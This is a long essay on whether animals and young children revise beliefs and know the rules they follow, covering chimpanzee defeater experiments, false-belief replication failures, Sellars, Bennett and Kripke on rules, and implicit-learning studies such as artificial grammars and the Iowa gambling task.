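The chimpanzees weren't ideal reasoners, though. IFLScience's *Chimps can revise beliefs when confronted with conflicting evidence* reports that they made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other (67–75% of the time).

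Chimpanzees could make these choices without thinking about evidence. By the second choice, the animal has had both clues, and it may follow a fixed ranking, with the sight of food first, sounds next and traces last. That ranking would produce the right choices in both experiments. A general preference for sight over sound would not, because in the second experiment the sound was the stronger clue. A chimpanzee could acquire the ranking by finding food more often after some clues than after others.

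Two further experiments make it harder to explain the results by a ranking alone. ScienceAlert describes one in which chimpanzees had strong evidence for one of three boxes, weak evidence for another and none for the third. When the experimenters took away the box with the strong evidence, the animals mostly chose the one with weak evidence. So the strong clue hadn't made them forget the weak one, though they would have made the same choice if they had simply ranked the remaining boxes.

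In the other, the experimenter gave a second weak clue about the same box. Sometimes she rattled the same piece of food again, and sometimes the chimpanzee heard another piece drop in. The second rattle added almost nothing to what the animal already knew. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* reports that the chimpanzees were significantly more likely to change their minds when they heard another piece drop in. This suggests they weren't just counting noises. But another piece of food makes a box a better prize, so a chimpanzee might choose that box without being any surer that it had food in it.

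### When the evidence itself goes bad

The fifth experiment used a kind of counter-evidence that philosophers call an undermining defeater. It surprised the researchers most. Jan Engelmann, one of them, told 404 Media that nobody really believed the chimpanzees would succeed.

Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, contrast this with the more ordinary kind, an overriding defeater, which gives you a reason to believe the opposite. You have one if you believe there are tomatoes in the pantry, then look and find none. But suppose a stranger tells you the way to the post office, and a traffic warden then warns you that the stranger is a habitual liar. You lose your reason for believing what the stranger said but gain no reason to think the post office is somewhere else, so the sensible response is to suspend judgment.

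The conference summary describes a similar experiment with 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box after seeing food in it through blurry glass. The experimenter then showed the chimpanzee a screen. On some trials the screen had a picture of an apple on it, which could explain what the chimpanzee had seen, and on others it was transparent, which left the original evidence intact. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box because it had rattled. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't.

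The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often when the experimenter had undermined the evidence (χ² = 16.27, df = 1, p < .001). The effect didn't differ detectably between sights and sounds (χ² = 0.11, df = 1, p = .743).

The leaf and the transparent screen are important controls. If the chimpanzees had switched because something new appeared, or because what came out of the box wasn't food, the leaf should have made them switch as often as the stone did. They apparently responded to whether the object could have produced the evidence. A ranking of clues doesn't explain this, because the chimpanzees started with the same kind of clue on both kinds of trial.

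Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees explicitly represent and weigh evidence as part of a reflective, metacognitive process. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that responding reflectively to reasons means being aware of why one holds a belief. On this reading, the chimpanzee thinks something like "I believed there was food in there because of the noise, but the noise was only a stone". If so, chimpanzees have beliefs about their beliefs, and Davidson was wrong that this requires language.

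But a chimpanzee could reach the same choice by thinking only about apples, stones and noises. Suppose the box has a 0.5 probability of containing the apple and, independently, a 0.1 probability of containing a stone, and that it rattles if it contains either. The probability of a rattle is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55, so hearing one raises the probability of the apple to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If the experimenter then reveals a stone, the probability of the apple falls back to 0.5, because the stone would have made the noise anyway and the noise is no longer evidence of the apple. If there is even a slight reason to favour the other box, the chimpanzee should now switch.

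Statisticians call this "explaining away". It takes a good understanding of what makes boxes rattle and would be impressive in any animal. But the chimpanzee only has to reason about the box, not about what it believed or why.

Engelmann (2025) wrote that the chimpanzees explicitly represent the "evidential relation", which he explained as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. This may be true without supporting the stronger conclusion, because a creature can know that stones rattle without knowing that it has beliefs. The connection between a rattle and an apple is a fact about the world, like the connection between dark clouds and rain.

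A defeater that gave the subject reason to doubt its own perception would be more revealing. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, imagine discovering that someone put a hallucinogenic pill in your coffee before you opened the cupboard and saw apples. You would have to doubt that the apples were there, even though you had learned nothing new about the cupboard. If a chimpanzee responded well to something like this, it would be much harder to describe the animal as thinking only about the food.

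Psychologists outside the study have also favoured the richer reading. Christopher Krupenye told Scientific American that the results suggest a rather complex awareness, though he is agnostic about how an animal without language would represent the propositions that people believe. He thinks chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. A stone rattling in a box is easy to picture, but it is harder to see what picture would represent the stone as *undermining a belief*, which is the part of the richer reading that bears on Davidson.

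### Evidence without the concept of belief

Melis and Blakey describe a middle way between thinking about beliefs and thinking only about boxes. They hold that a creature responding to an undermining defeater must identify something as evidence and judge it likely to mislead. Someone could object that this requires the concept of belief, because evidence is always evidence for *believing* something. Melis and Blakey accept that a full grasp of the concept of evidence requires the concept of belief, but they think a partial grasp comes earlier. A small child can pick out a glass and talk about it before she can say what it is for. In the same way, she might judge some evidence to be bad before she understands that evidence supports beliefs.

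They also explain how she might get there. Suppose a new colleague, Sam, says he will be at a meeting, join you for lunch and send you a document, and does none of these things. Each time, you just replace a belief with its opposite. Then you notice that the false beliefs all came from Sam, and you stop relying on what he says. A creature could correct its beliefs and generalise without thinking about beliefs, and the two abilities together produce a judgment about a source of evidence.

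If this account is correct, it is a problem for Davidson. Chimpanzees that respond to undermining defeaters either have the concept of belief, in which case the concept doesn't require language, or can assess their evidence without the concept, in which case it is less clear why a believer should need it. Davidson could avoid this choice by saying that the chimpanzees respond only to facts about stones and apples, and the calculation above suggests that he could be right. But he would still have to explain why a creature that revises its view of the food so well has no beliefs about the food.

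Blakey and colleagues tested whether animals can come to distrust a source that is repeatedly wrong, using 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. In each trial, a person indicated one of two screens, and the subject then looked for a reward. One person always indicated the correct screen, and the other did so only half the time. Both people indicated the screen first by crouching, then by lifting something and then by making a sound. A subject that had merely learned to ignore the unreliable person's crouching would have to learn again when that person switched to lifting, whereas one that distrusted the person would be wary from the first trial with the new signal.

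None of the groups distinguished between the two people. When the subjects finally had to choose between them, they followed the reliable one in 49.78% of trials, about the rate expected by chance. But all three groups became less willing to follow anyone, the children most of all. They may have concluded that people in this game were unreliable, or just become increasingly unsure what to do. Blakey and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

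This doesn't contradict the chimpanzee results, because the dogs, pigs and children had a task that was harder in one way. They had to infer from a few misleading trials that someone was unreliable, whereas the chimpanzees saw the stone or the picture. It also doesn't show that they failed for lack of language. Two-year-olds are already learning to talk, and the dogs still followed human signals in about 91% of trials on average, so their eagerness to do what people indicate may have contributed to their failure.

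One more chimpanzee experiment in the conference summary bears on Davidson's claim that the idea of error comes from communication. A chimpanzee chose a box, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when it couldn't see the evidence itself. The 22 chimpanzees changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round (z = 2.02, p = .043).

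This is like Davidson's triangle without the language. Two creatures disagree about where a piece of food is, and one takes the other's choice more seriously when the other is better informed. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, and a chimpanzee might have learned that food tends to be where a well-placed rival goes. But disagreement can evidently affect what a chimpanzee does without talking, as Roskies suggested.

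### Understanding that someone else is wrong

Psychologists have mostly studied the concept of belief by asking whether children and animals understand other people's mistakes. *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* describes the classic test, in which a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. At about four, children start to say he will look in the blue cupboard.

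In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon measured how long 15-month-olds looked, to avoid relying on spoken answers. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* explains, the infants looked longer when an actor searched for her toy where it had moved in her absence than when she searched where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief, but they may have expected something simpler, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. That rule makes the same prediction here without mentioning beliefs.

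In another influential study, published in 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tracked the eyes of 25-month-olds to see where they expected a woman to reach. In one condition, the woman watched a puppet put a ball in the left box and then move it to the right one. She turned away, and the puppet took the ball away. If the children understood what she believed, they should have looked to the right when she turned back. In the other condition, she turned away while the ball was still in the left box, so she missed both its move to the right and its removal. The children should then have looked to the left. A child who always looked at the ball's last hiding place would look to the correct side in the first condition but not in the second. Most of the 20 children whose data the researchers analysed looked to the correct side.

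Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to repeat it with 48 two- to three-year-olds and again with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children in Copenhagen and Budapest. Their team included two of the original researchers and used the original films with only a small change to the sound.

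Only 49 of the 160 children met all the conditions for the main analysis. They had to pay attention and look to the correct side on a practice trial, when the woman knew where the ball was. Of these 49, 22 looked to the correct side on the false-belief trial, which is no better than chance (p = .568).

Kampis and colleagues don't conclude that two-year-olds lack an understanding of false belief. On the practice trial, only 49 of the 90 attentive children looked to the correct side, although this didn't require thinking about a false belief. Since the test didn't reliably get children to predict even this easy action, it can't show whether they can predict a harder one. Still, the original study can no longer serve as evidence that two-year-olds understand false belief.

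ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers, first tested whether people's eye movements distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* reports that the eye movements of 703 adults did, but those of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not do so as predicted. Toddlers in pilot studies had nevertheless anticipated simple actions towards a goal. The test didn't involve false beliefs, and the toddlers may have understood more than their eye movements showed. But it would be strange to rely on eye movements to show that toddlers understand false belief when those movements don't reliably show that toddlers can tell knowledge from ignorance.

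These failures weaken the part of Roskies's case that relied on Onishi and Baillargeon's study of 15-month-olds. That study used a different method from Southgate's, so the failed replications don't refute it, but Kampis and colleagues note that researchers have also failed to replicate other nonverbal tests of false belief. Roskies's objection to Davidson still holds, however, because if children first understand false belief at about four, younger children who can talk have beliefs without this understanding.

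Evidence from apes, monkeys and deaf children is mixed. Kampis and colleagues report that in newer versions of Southgate's test, apes and monkeys have anticipated what someone with a false belief will do. If those results hold up, language isn't necessary for at least a basic understanding of false belief. Kampis and colleagues also cite studies in which deaf children who grew up with little exposure to language differed from other children on such tests. This suggests that language helps children develop the understanding, as Davidson would expect, but it doesn't show that language is the only way to acquire it.

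## The difference between following a rule and knowing it

Even if the rat believes there is food in the left box, it may not know its own rule of going where the food last was. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars showed why following a rule can't always require already knowing it, even though someone who doesn't know a rule may seem only to happen to do what it requires.

### Sellars's regress

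In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars examined the idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. One rule might be to say "red" when someone asks the colour of a ripe tomato. To obey it in the full sense, a child must know what the rule requires and say "red" because the rule requires it. But the rule is a sentence, and it mentions the word "red". So before she could learn her first word, the child would have to understand a language for talking about words. That language has rules too, and to learn those she would need another language, and so on without end.

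Sellars thought it was no accident that children's words fit the rules. On his view, a child's speech has its pattern *because of* the pattern, even though she doesn't intend it. Auerbach, in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, quotes Sellars's later definition of such "pattern-governed" behaviour, on which reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to behave in ways that fit the pattern and extinguished the tendency to behave in ways that don't. Parents, who know the rule, smile when the child calls a tomato red and correct her when she calls a lime red, but she need not know the rule herself.

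The rat is in much the same position, except that it was trained by food. Going back to the last box got it food, so it kept going back. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains the rule-governed moves that he thinks give words their meaning, but the regress doesn't depend on those details. Fodor would have stopped the regress differently, by saying that children work out the rules of their first language in an innate inner language. But then the rules of the inner language shape the thinking of someone who never learned them, so he too needs rules that work without anyone knowing them.

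### What Bennett's bees lack

The British philosopher Jonathan Bennett asked what we would have to add to an animal before we could say that it had a rule. In Bennett (1986), *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, he recalls starting with an amoeba that oozes away from a drop of acid. He asked himself why this didn't show that the amoeba thought there was acid behind it, and couldn't answer.

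Bennett's book *Rationality* (1964) uses honeybees instead. A bee that has found food dances in the hive, and the dance varies with the food's location, so other bees can fly there. Dennett explains in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality* that Bennett thought rules "cover" the dances but that bees don't *have* rules according to which they dance. To have a rule, a creature must be able to break it. If a sick bee dances in the wrong direction, we could call that a breach or just say our description of bees has exceptions.

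Bennett therefore imagined bees that make a special movement, which he called denial, if and only if they have just seen a dance or a flight that they know to be against the rules. The bees have to know this, because a bee that buzzed whenever a dance didn't match its own last flight might do so without understanding the rules.

To have reasons, the bees must be able to do more than deny claims, because otherwise a single bee could deny everything and leave the colony with no reasons for any claim. The other bees must be able to object that a reason is bad. Bennett thought that to do this, a bee must grasp that such a reason would be bad whenever anyone gave it, which is a general thought. He also gave his imaginary bees dances about the past and the future. He concluded that people differ from other animals in being able to think about the past and the general, and that both kinds of thought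 require language.

This would count against a rat's knowing its rule, since "go where the food last was" is general and refers to the past. In 1986 Bennett still considered his arguments worth taking seriously, though he had never held that all belief requires language. *On Being Simple Minded* notes that he gave no clear opinion on whether real bees have beliefs. But he went from the claim that creatures without language can't show general beliefs in their behaviour to the conclusion that they can't have them. That inference is doubtful unless a belief is nothing more than what a creature can show.

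Dennett objects that Bennett left out a stage. When a predator chases gazelles, some of them leap high into the air. Only a strong, fast gazelle can safely do this, so the predator does better to chase another one. Evolution has favoured leaping for this reason, but neither animal has to know the reason. Dennett distinguishes doing something for a reason, which even trees do, from *having* a reason, which requires being a reasoner. He adds that small children communicate thousands of times before they clearly have reasons for what they say, and that Bennett's strict view would imply they weren't communicating.

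### Which rule did the learner learn?

So far it has been easy to say what the rat's rule is. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised a problem about what could make any such statement true. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as follows:

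x ⊕ y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

The sceptic says she should answer 5 if she wants to go on using the word as before. Every sum she has done fits both functions, and she never gave herself an instruction about this one. An instruction to combine two heaps of marbles and count them wouldn't help, because the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, but he wanted to know which fact about her makes it false.

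The same holds for the rat. Suppose it has been to the boxes on 100 days and will go on 10 more days, choosing left or right each time. It could continue in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each of these follows some rule that also fits everything the rat has done so far.

An obvious answer is that the woman was *disposed* to say 125 all along. One difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), is that some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. She therefore has no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri though we could never get it there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be there and still be the same kind of glass, but a woman who could add those numbers might need a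 brain the size of the universe.

The other difficulty, which is more serious for the rat, is that people are disposed to make mistakes. If the answers a boy would give determined his rule, then a boy who regularly forgot to carry the one would be following some odd rule perfectly. Suppose the rat's memory lasts three days, and after that it always goes left. Its behavior would fit two different rules. Its rule may be to go where the food last was, which it fails to follow when it forgets. Or its rule may be to go where the food last was if no more than three days have passed, and otherwise to go left, which it always follows.

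David Lewis answered that adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while "quadding" them is not. In his view, some functions are more natural than others, and we should credit people with the more natural one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that it is unclear what makes a mathematical function natural. They also point out that the woman knows 125 fits what she meant without working out which hypothesis about her is the most natural. This second criticism matters less for the rat, because we only want to know which rule it has, and nobody claims that it knows the rule.

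Millikan could say that the rat's memory is for finding food, so when it fades after three days it is failing, and going left isn't part of the rule. The memory's past successes are finite too, and they fit both rules. But a clause about what to do after three days never helped the rat find food, so it doesn't help explain why the memory exists. I think the argument depends on this last step, and Kripke's sceptic would ask why explanations should settle what counts as a mistake.

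Kripke's solution, which he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to accept that there is no such fact about the woman taken alone. We may still say that she means addition, as long as her answers agree with those of the people around her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* contrasts this sort of view with the ordinary assumption that what we meant by a word in the past determines how we should use it now. A solitary rat has no community to agree with, so on Kripke's solution there may be nothing for it to get wrong.

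If researchers looked inside the rat and found a memory with two settings and nothing that counted days, they could rule out the hypothesis that the rat was counting to three. They still couldn't tell from this which of its trips were mistakes. Kripke made a similar point about calculating machines. Whether an output is a malfunction depends on what the machine is supposed to do, which its wiring alone doesn't determine.

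### From knowledge in a system to knowledge for it

Even when it is clear which rule a learner has, the learner may be able to follow it but do nothing else with it. In "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described this as knowledge *in* the system that is not yet knowledge *to* the system. Karmiloff-Smith called the change representational redescription. In *Beyond modularity*, she defined it as a process by which information already in a cognitive system gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that system.

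She based the idea on studies of children, which Thomas and Johnson (2025) describe in *Thinking Developmentally from Constructivism to Neuroconstructivism*. In one study, children tried to balance wooden blocks on a thin metal bar. Some blocks were heavier at one end, occasionally because of a hidden weight. Four- and five-year-olds moved each block about by feel until it balanced. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse in some respects, because they believed that things balance in the middle and kept starting there. Eight- and nine-year-olds stopped to think first, and some could explain that a block is sometimes heavier on one side.

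So a five-year-old and an eight-year-old may both balance the block while having very different knowledge of how to do it. French-speaking children's use of words like "the" and "my" changed in a similar way. Between four and five they began to choose the right word. Later they sometimes started on a wrong word, then stopped and corrected themselves. They could not say why they had chosen a word until later still, when one eight-year-old explained that she had said "the book" because there was just one.

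In another study, Karmiloff-Smith asked eight children aged four to six to draw a man with two heads. She expected them to fail. Seven of the eight drew a second head, but went on to draw a second body as well, with its own arms and legs. This suggests that before redescription is complete, children can run their routine for drawing a man from beginning to end but can't easily take it apart.

Karmiloff-Smith proposed at least four levels, from implicit knowledge to knowledge that a child can put into words. According to Thomas and Johnson, she eventually gave up that specific model. The model also left some things unexplained, such as why adults who have spoken perfectly for decades still can't state most of the grammar they use. Carassa and Tirassa (1994), in *Representational redescription and cognitive architectures*, object that the model describes how people use knowledge, not how they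 represent it. On that reading, the older children might have the same routine for drawing a man as the younger ones, but better access to its parts.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought redescription came before language and helped make it possible, so some other mammals might be capable of redescription. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, suspects that redescription depends on language. He imagines a child whose mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" The child repeats the words near the stove, and at other times too, before she understands them. They become labels that she can store, recall and compare, and eventually she can use silent labels of her own. A dog may be as good as we are at telling cats from other things, but it has no such labels, so it can't ask itself whether it knows what a cat is.

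Dennett admits that this is speculation. The children's self-corrections came before their explanations, which shows that someone can monitor her use of a rule before she can state it. But all these children could already talk, so the studies can't show whether a creature without language could monitor its use of a rule.

### Grades of explicitness

Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, give a more exact account of what becomes explicit. Take someone who knows that the animal in front of her is a cat. There is a content (this is a cat), an attitude (knowing) and a person who has it. She represents one of these explicitly if she has an inner state whose function is to indicate it, and would be in a different state if it were otherwise. This gives three grades:

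| What she represents | Example |
|---|---|
| The content | This is a cat |
| The content and the attitude | It is known that this is a cat |
| The content, the attitude and herself | I know that this is a cat |

At the lowest grade, the state works as knowledge because she acts on it as true, but she doesn't represent it as knowledge. Dienes and Perner compare this to keeping the content in a "knowledge box" and relying on whatever is in it. The content itself can also be partly implicit. In a game they borrow from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, a player calls out "cat" or "dog" as each animal appears. The word expresses only the kind of animal, and the listener has to understand that *this* animal is a cat.

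Dienes and Perner's discussion of pretence in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction* helps explain the difference between following a rule and knowing it. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone might keep "this is a telephone" in a pretend box, separate from her knowledge box, which would stop her from really expecting it to ring. But she would know what she was pretending only if her knowledge box also contained something about the pretence. Similarly, a rat might have its rule in a form that controls where it runs, but it would know the rule only if it also represented, as a fact, that this was its rule. Dienes and Perner connect the most explicit grade of knowledge with consciousness, on the theory that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it.

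In *Implicit and explicit knowledge*, Hampton questions whether implicit knowledge is just explicit knowledge with some parts left out. It may take a quite different form. A network's rule might depend on thousands of connection strengths, none of which stands for "food" or "last". To know such a rule, the network would have to build a new representation of it, which could be inaccurate.

### Five requirements

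These arguments suggest five things that a learner would need in order to recognise that it had acquired a rule:

- Its behaviour fits the rule.
- One inner state carries the rule and produces the behaviour.
- The learner can use that state for other purposes.
- The learner represents the rule as its own.
- This representation depends on the state itself.

A rat that follows its own scent trail meets only the first requirement, and Sellars's regress shows that any learner must be able to start there. The spreadsheet that doubles each number meets the first two, because its formula produces the results. The state that carries the rule needn't be in one place, but researchers must be able to change the behaviour as the rule predicts by changing or removing that state. If they can't, as with the chess program that gets its queen out early, there is no state for the learner to know about.

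The children who drew two bodies show why other uses matter. They could draw a man by routine, but they couldn't yet use part of that routine for something new. A rat that could use its rule only for running to boxes would be in a similar position. If it could also use the rule to predict where another rat would run, it would be a little closer to knowing the rule.

Representing a rule *as one's own* takes more than representing the rule. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was his. He had known something about himself without knowing that it was about him. Similarly, a rat might learn from films of a rat that the rat in them always went where the food last was, without ever connecting that rat with itself.

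### Learning one's rule by watching oneself

The requirement that the representation depend on the state itself is the most disputed, because people can learn their own rules in another way. Suppose a woman looks through old photographs and notices that in every restaurant she is sitting where she can see the door. She now knows that she follows this rule and that it is hers, but anyone with the photographs could have learned the same thing. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that we learn about ourselves in much the same way as we learn about other people, so he would not consider her knowledge inferior.

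Kripke and Crispin Wright provide an opposing case. When the woman adding 68 and 57 says that 125 fits what she meant by "plus", she doesn't infer what she meant from her earlier sums. She couldn't anyway, since those sums fit quus equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright thinks a theory of meaning must explain how people can know what they mean without inference and usually be right. One could reply that she makes the inference too quickly to notice.

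In principle, an experimenter could tell the two kinds of knowledge apart by secretly changing the rule. Suppose that while someone slept, a surgeon altered the state that makes her sit facing the door, so that she would now sit with her back to it. If she knew her rule only from photographs, she would still describe the old one when she woke, but if her knowledge depended on that state, she could describe the new one before ever acting on it.

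In an intermediate case, she might imagine walking into a restaurant, notice which chair she was drawn to, and work out her rule from that. Her answer would change as soon as the state did, but she would still be watching herself, if only in imagination. It seems best to treat dependence on the state as a requirement for introspection but not for knowing one's rule. But a learner that knew its rule only from its past behaviour would know no more about it than a careful observer would.

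### Thinking about a thought without a sentence

If Bermúdez is right, no creature without language can represent a rule as its own. In *Thinking Without Words*, he argues that a thought can be the object of another thought only if a sentence expresses it. To consider whether one thought supports another, he says, a thinker has to hold them in mind in a form that reveals their structure, because what follows from a thought depends on its structure. He argues that only the sentences of a public language meet this requirement. The sentences of an inner language of thought would have structure, but thinkers aren't aware of them, and pictures and maps, which thinkers can be aware of, lack the kind of structure that logic requires.

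The rat's rule illustrates Bermúdez's point well. A picture can show food in the left box, but it is hard to draw "if the food was on the left last time, go left". His argument is less convincing where he assumes that a thinker must have the whole thought in mind to think about it. Someone can think that the last thing her teacher said was wrong without remembering exactly what it was. Perhaps a creature could likewise have an inner signal that picked out one of its states and marked it as unreliable. Bermúdez could answer that this creature wouldn't be able to tell *why* the state was unreliable or what else it should give up, and that seems true. Still, the signal would serve some of the same functions as a thought about a thought, even though it would be something less.

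The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks animals have something of this kind. In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), she argues that a creature can assess its own thinking through feelings, such as certainty or the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. These feelings respond to how the thinking is going, for instance how quickly and easily an answer comes, and they help guide actions such as answering, looking again or giving up. She calls their content non-conceptual, because a creature can feel unsure without having the concept of belief or of any other mental state.

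The chimpanzees that swapped a guess for half a grape could have been acting on a feeling of how certain they were, though an estimate of probability would also explain their choices. If Proust is right, Bermúdez's argument doesn't rule out every way for a creature without words to monitor its own mind. Bermúdez could accept this, since he wouldn't count a feeling of certainty as a thought about a thought.

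It also falls short of knowing a rule. A rat with such feelings might be sure the morning after a meal and unsure a week later, and it could sensibly check both boxes when it was unsure. Its feelings would depend on the state that steers it to the food, but they wouldn't represent the rule. The woman with the photographs knows what her rule is, though she may never have felt anything when she followed it.

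## What people and animals know of the rules they have learned

People are the easiest learners to test for whether they have noticed their own rule, because an experimenter can ask them. They fail surprisingly often. Most experiments test only one or two of the five requirements for recognising one's own rule, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another.

### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

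The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced a method called artificial grammar learning in 1967. *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* describes the usual procedure, in which people first memorise meaningless strings of letters. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules, without saying what the rules were, and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules. People typically do this better than chance, but they can say almost nothing about the rules.

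*Unconscious knowledge* lists some strings from one such grammar:

xmxrttvtm, vttvtrm, xmmxrvm, vtvtm, xxrvtm

A grammar of this kind works like a system of one-way roads. Each letter is a road from one junction to another, and a string follows the rules if its letters form a route from the entrance to the exit. It would be very hard to work out the map from the strings alone. Reber concluded that people learn the grammar implicitly.

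In 1992 Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire reported that amnesic patients sorted new strings about as well as healthy people did, although they were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. This suggests that people can sort new strings without consciously remembering the examples.

But people may be learning something much simpler than the grammar. All five strings above begin with *x* or *v* and end in *m*. Five letters can form 25 ordered pairs, but only 14 appear in these strings. Someone who had noticed this would reject "vtxvt", which ends in the wrong letter and contains two unfamiliar pairs, *tx* and *xv*. If the experimenter asked her for the rules, she could honestly say that she had no idea. *Concurrent visual sequence learning* cites evidence from Pierre Perruchet and Sébastien Pacton that people may rely on explicit knowledge of fragments like these.

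People may not even need fragments to make these judgments. According to *Cross-situational word learning is both implicit and strategic*, computer modelling suggests that they could just compare each new string with the ones they remember and accept it if it is similar enough overall. This could also explain how the amnesic patients were able to judge new strings, if a memory too faint for recognising a particular string can still make a similar one seem familiar.

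Both explanations suggest that the experimenter may have asked about the wrong rule. A person who accepts strings made of familiar pairs behaves roughly in line with the grammar, but none of her internal states represents it, so she has no internal grammar to know about. Her actual rule is to accept familiar pairs, and she might describe it quite well if asked.

In later experiments, researchers changed the letters between the two stages, so that every *v* became, say, a *b*. People still did better than chance, though usually not as well as with the original letters. This tests whether people can use what they learned in a new setting. Knowing letter pairs wouldn't help them, but remembering an example might, because strings like "vttvt" and "bkkbk" have the same pattern of repetitions. Someone could notice that resemblance without having learned the grammar. *Does complexity matter?*, a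 meta-analysis of experiments with artificial grammars, lists learning from examples and learning abstract rules as rival theories of what people acquire.

### Betting on one's own answers

Asking people to state the rules misses anything they can't put into words, so researchers have also asked them how sure they are of each answer. If someone says she is only guessing but does better than chance, she seems to have knowledge that she doesn't know she has. If she is right equally often whether she feels sure or unsure, she can't tell when she is using that knowledge.

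*Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment in which people sorted 65% of strings correctly (chance would be 50%; p < .05) when they said they were literally guessing. Their accuracy also didn't rise detectably with their confidence.

People may use the word "guess" differently, though, and some may be shy about claiming to know. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey tried to avoid this by having people bet on their answers. Someone who wants to win money and knows when she is right should bet high on her right answers and low on her wrong ones. *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) reproduces the results of several of these experiments. In the one with an artificial grammar, people sorted 80.5% of strings correctly but bet high on only 42.5%. Persaud and colleagues then told them the rules and gave them less time to look at each string, so that they wouldn't become much more accurate.

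Persaud and colleagues also tested GY, a man with brain damage that left him blind in part of his visual field. He can often say where something is in that area while insisting that he doesn't see it, a condition called blindsight. The table shows how often people bet high after right and wrong answers, calculated from figures in Pasquali and colleagues. The figures for people who knew the rules are approximate.

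| Who was betting | Answers right | High bets when right | High bets when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar learners, before hearing the rules | 80.5% | 45% | 33% |
| Grammar learners, after hearing the rules | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| GY, with faint stimuli in his blind area | 74% | 16% | 23% |
| GY, with clearly visible stimuli | 90% | 80% | 20% |

With faint stimuli, GY was right about three times in four, but his bets gave no sign that he could tell which answers were right. The grammar learners bet high a little more often when they were right, even before they heard the rules, so they may have had some idea of when they knew.

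The learners' low bets may mean that they didn't know how well they were doing, or just that they hated losing money. Suppose a high bet wins or loses £2 and a low one wins or loses £1. Someone who is right 80.5% of the time gains £1.22 on average from a high bet (0.805 × 2 − 0.195 × 2), but only £0.61 from a low one. If she knew how accurate she was, she would do best to bet high on every string. But cautious people bet low even when they know something, which is partly why Zoltán Dienes and Anil Seth criticised betting as a measure of awareness.

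Even perfect bets wouldn't show that someone knew the rule. A native speaker of English can be certain that "the red big ball" sounds wrong without knowing of any rule about the order of adjectives. Dienes and Ryan Scott distinguish knowing that a string is right from knowing what makes it right, and a person can be aware of the first kind without being aware of the second. Bets and confidence ratings measure awareness of whether an answer is right, but Reber originally asked about the rule.

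### Four decks of cards

Psychologists have also argued about whether people know what they are doing in the Iowa gambling task. As *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity* explains, players choose cards from four decks, trying to win as much money as they can. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D but carry larger losses. If ten cards from A pay $100 each and bring $1,250 in penalties, the player loses $250. If ten cards from C pay $50 each and bring $250 in penalties, she gains $250. Most healthy people learn to avoid A and B.

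In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players made good choices before they knew why those choices were good. Players' skin also began to conduct electricity better, a sign of arousal, before they chose from a bad deck. The researchers interrupted the game to ask players what they understood about it. They said a player had a "hunch" if she thought the bad decks, A and B, were riskier but couldn't explain why, and that she had reached the "conceptual" stage if she could. On their account, the bodily signal came before either stage and helped steer players away from the bad decks.

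*Emotion-based learning* reports that players were asked what they knew about what was going on in the game and how they felt about it. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected that these questions were too vague. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes their own questionnaire, which asked players to rate each deck and explain the rating, and to say what the deck paid on average, how large its losses were, and how many losses to expect in ten cards. With these questions, Maia and McClelland found that players who chose well usually knew enough about the decks to explain their choices.

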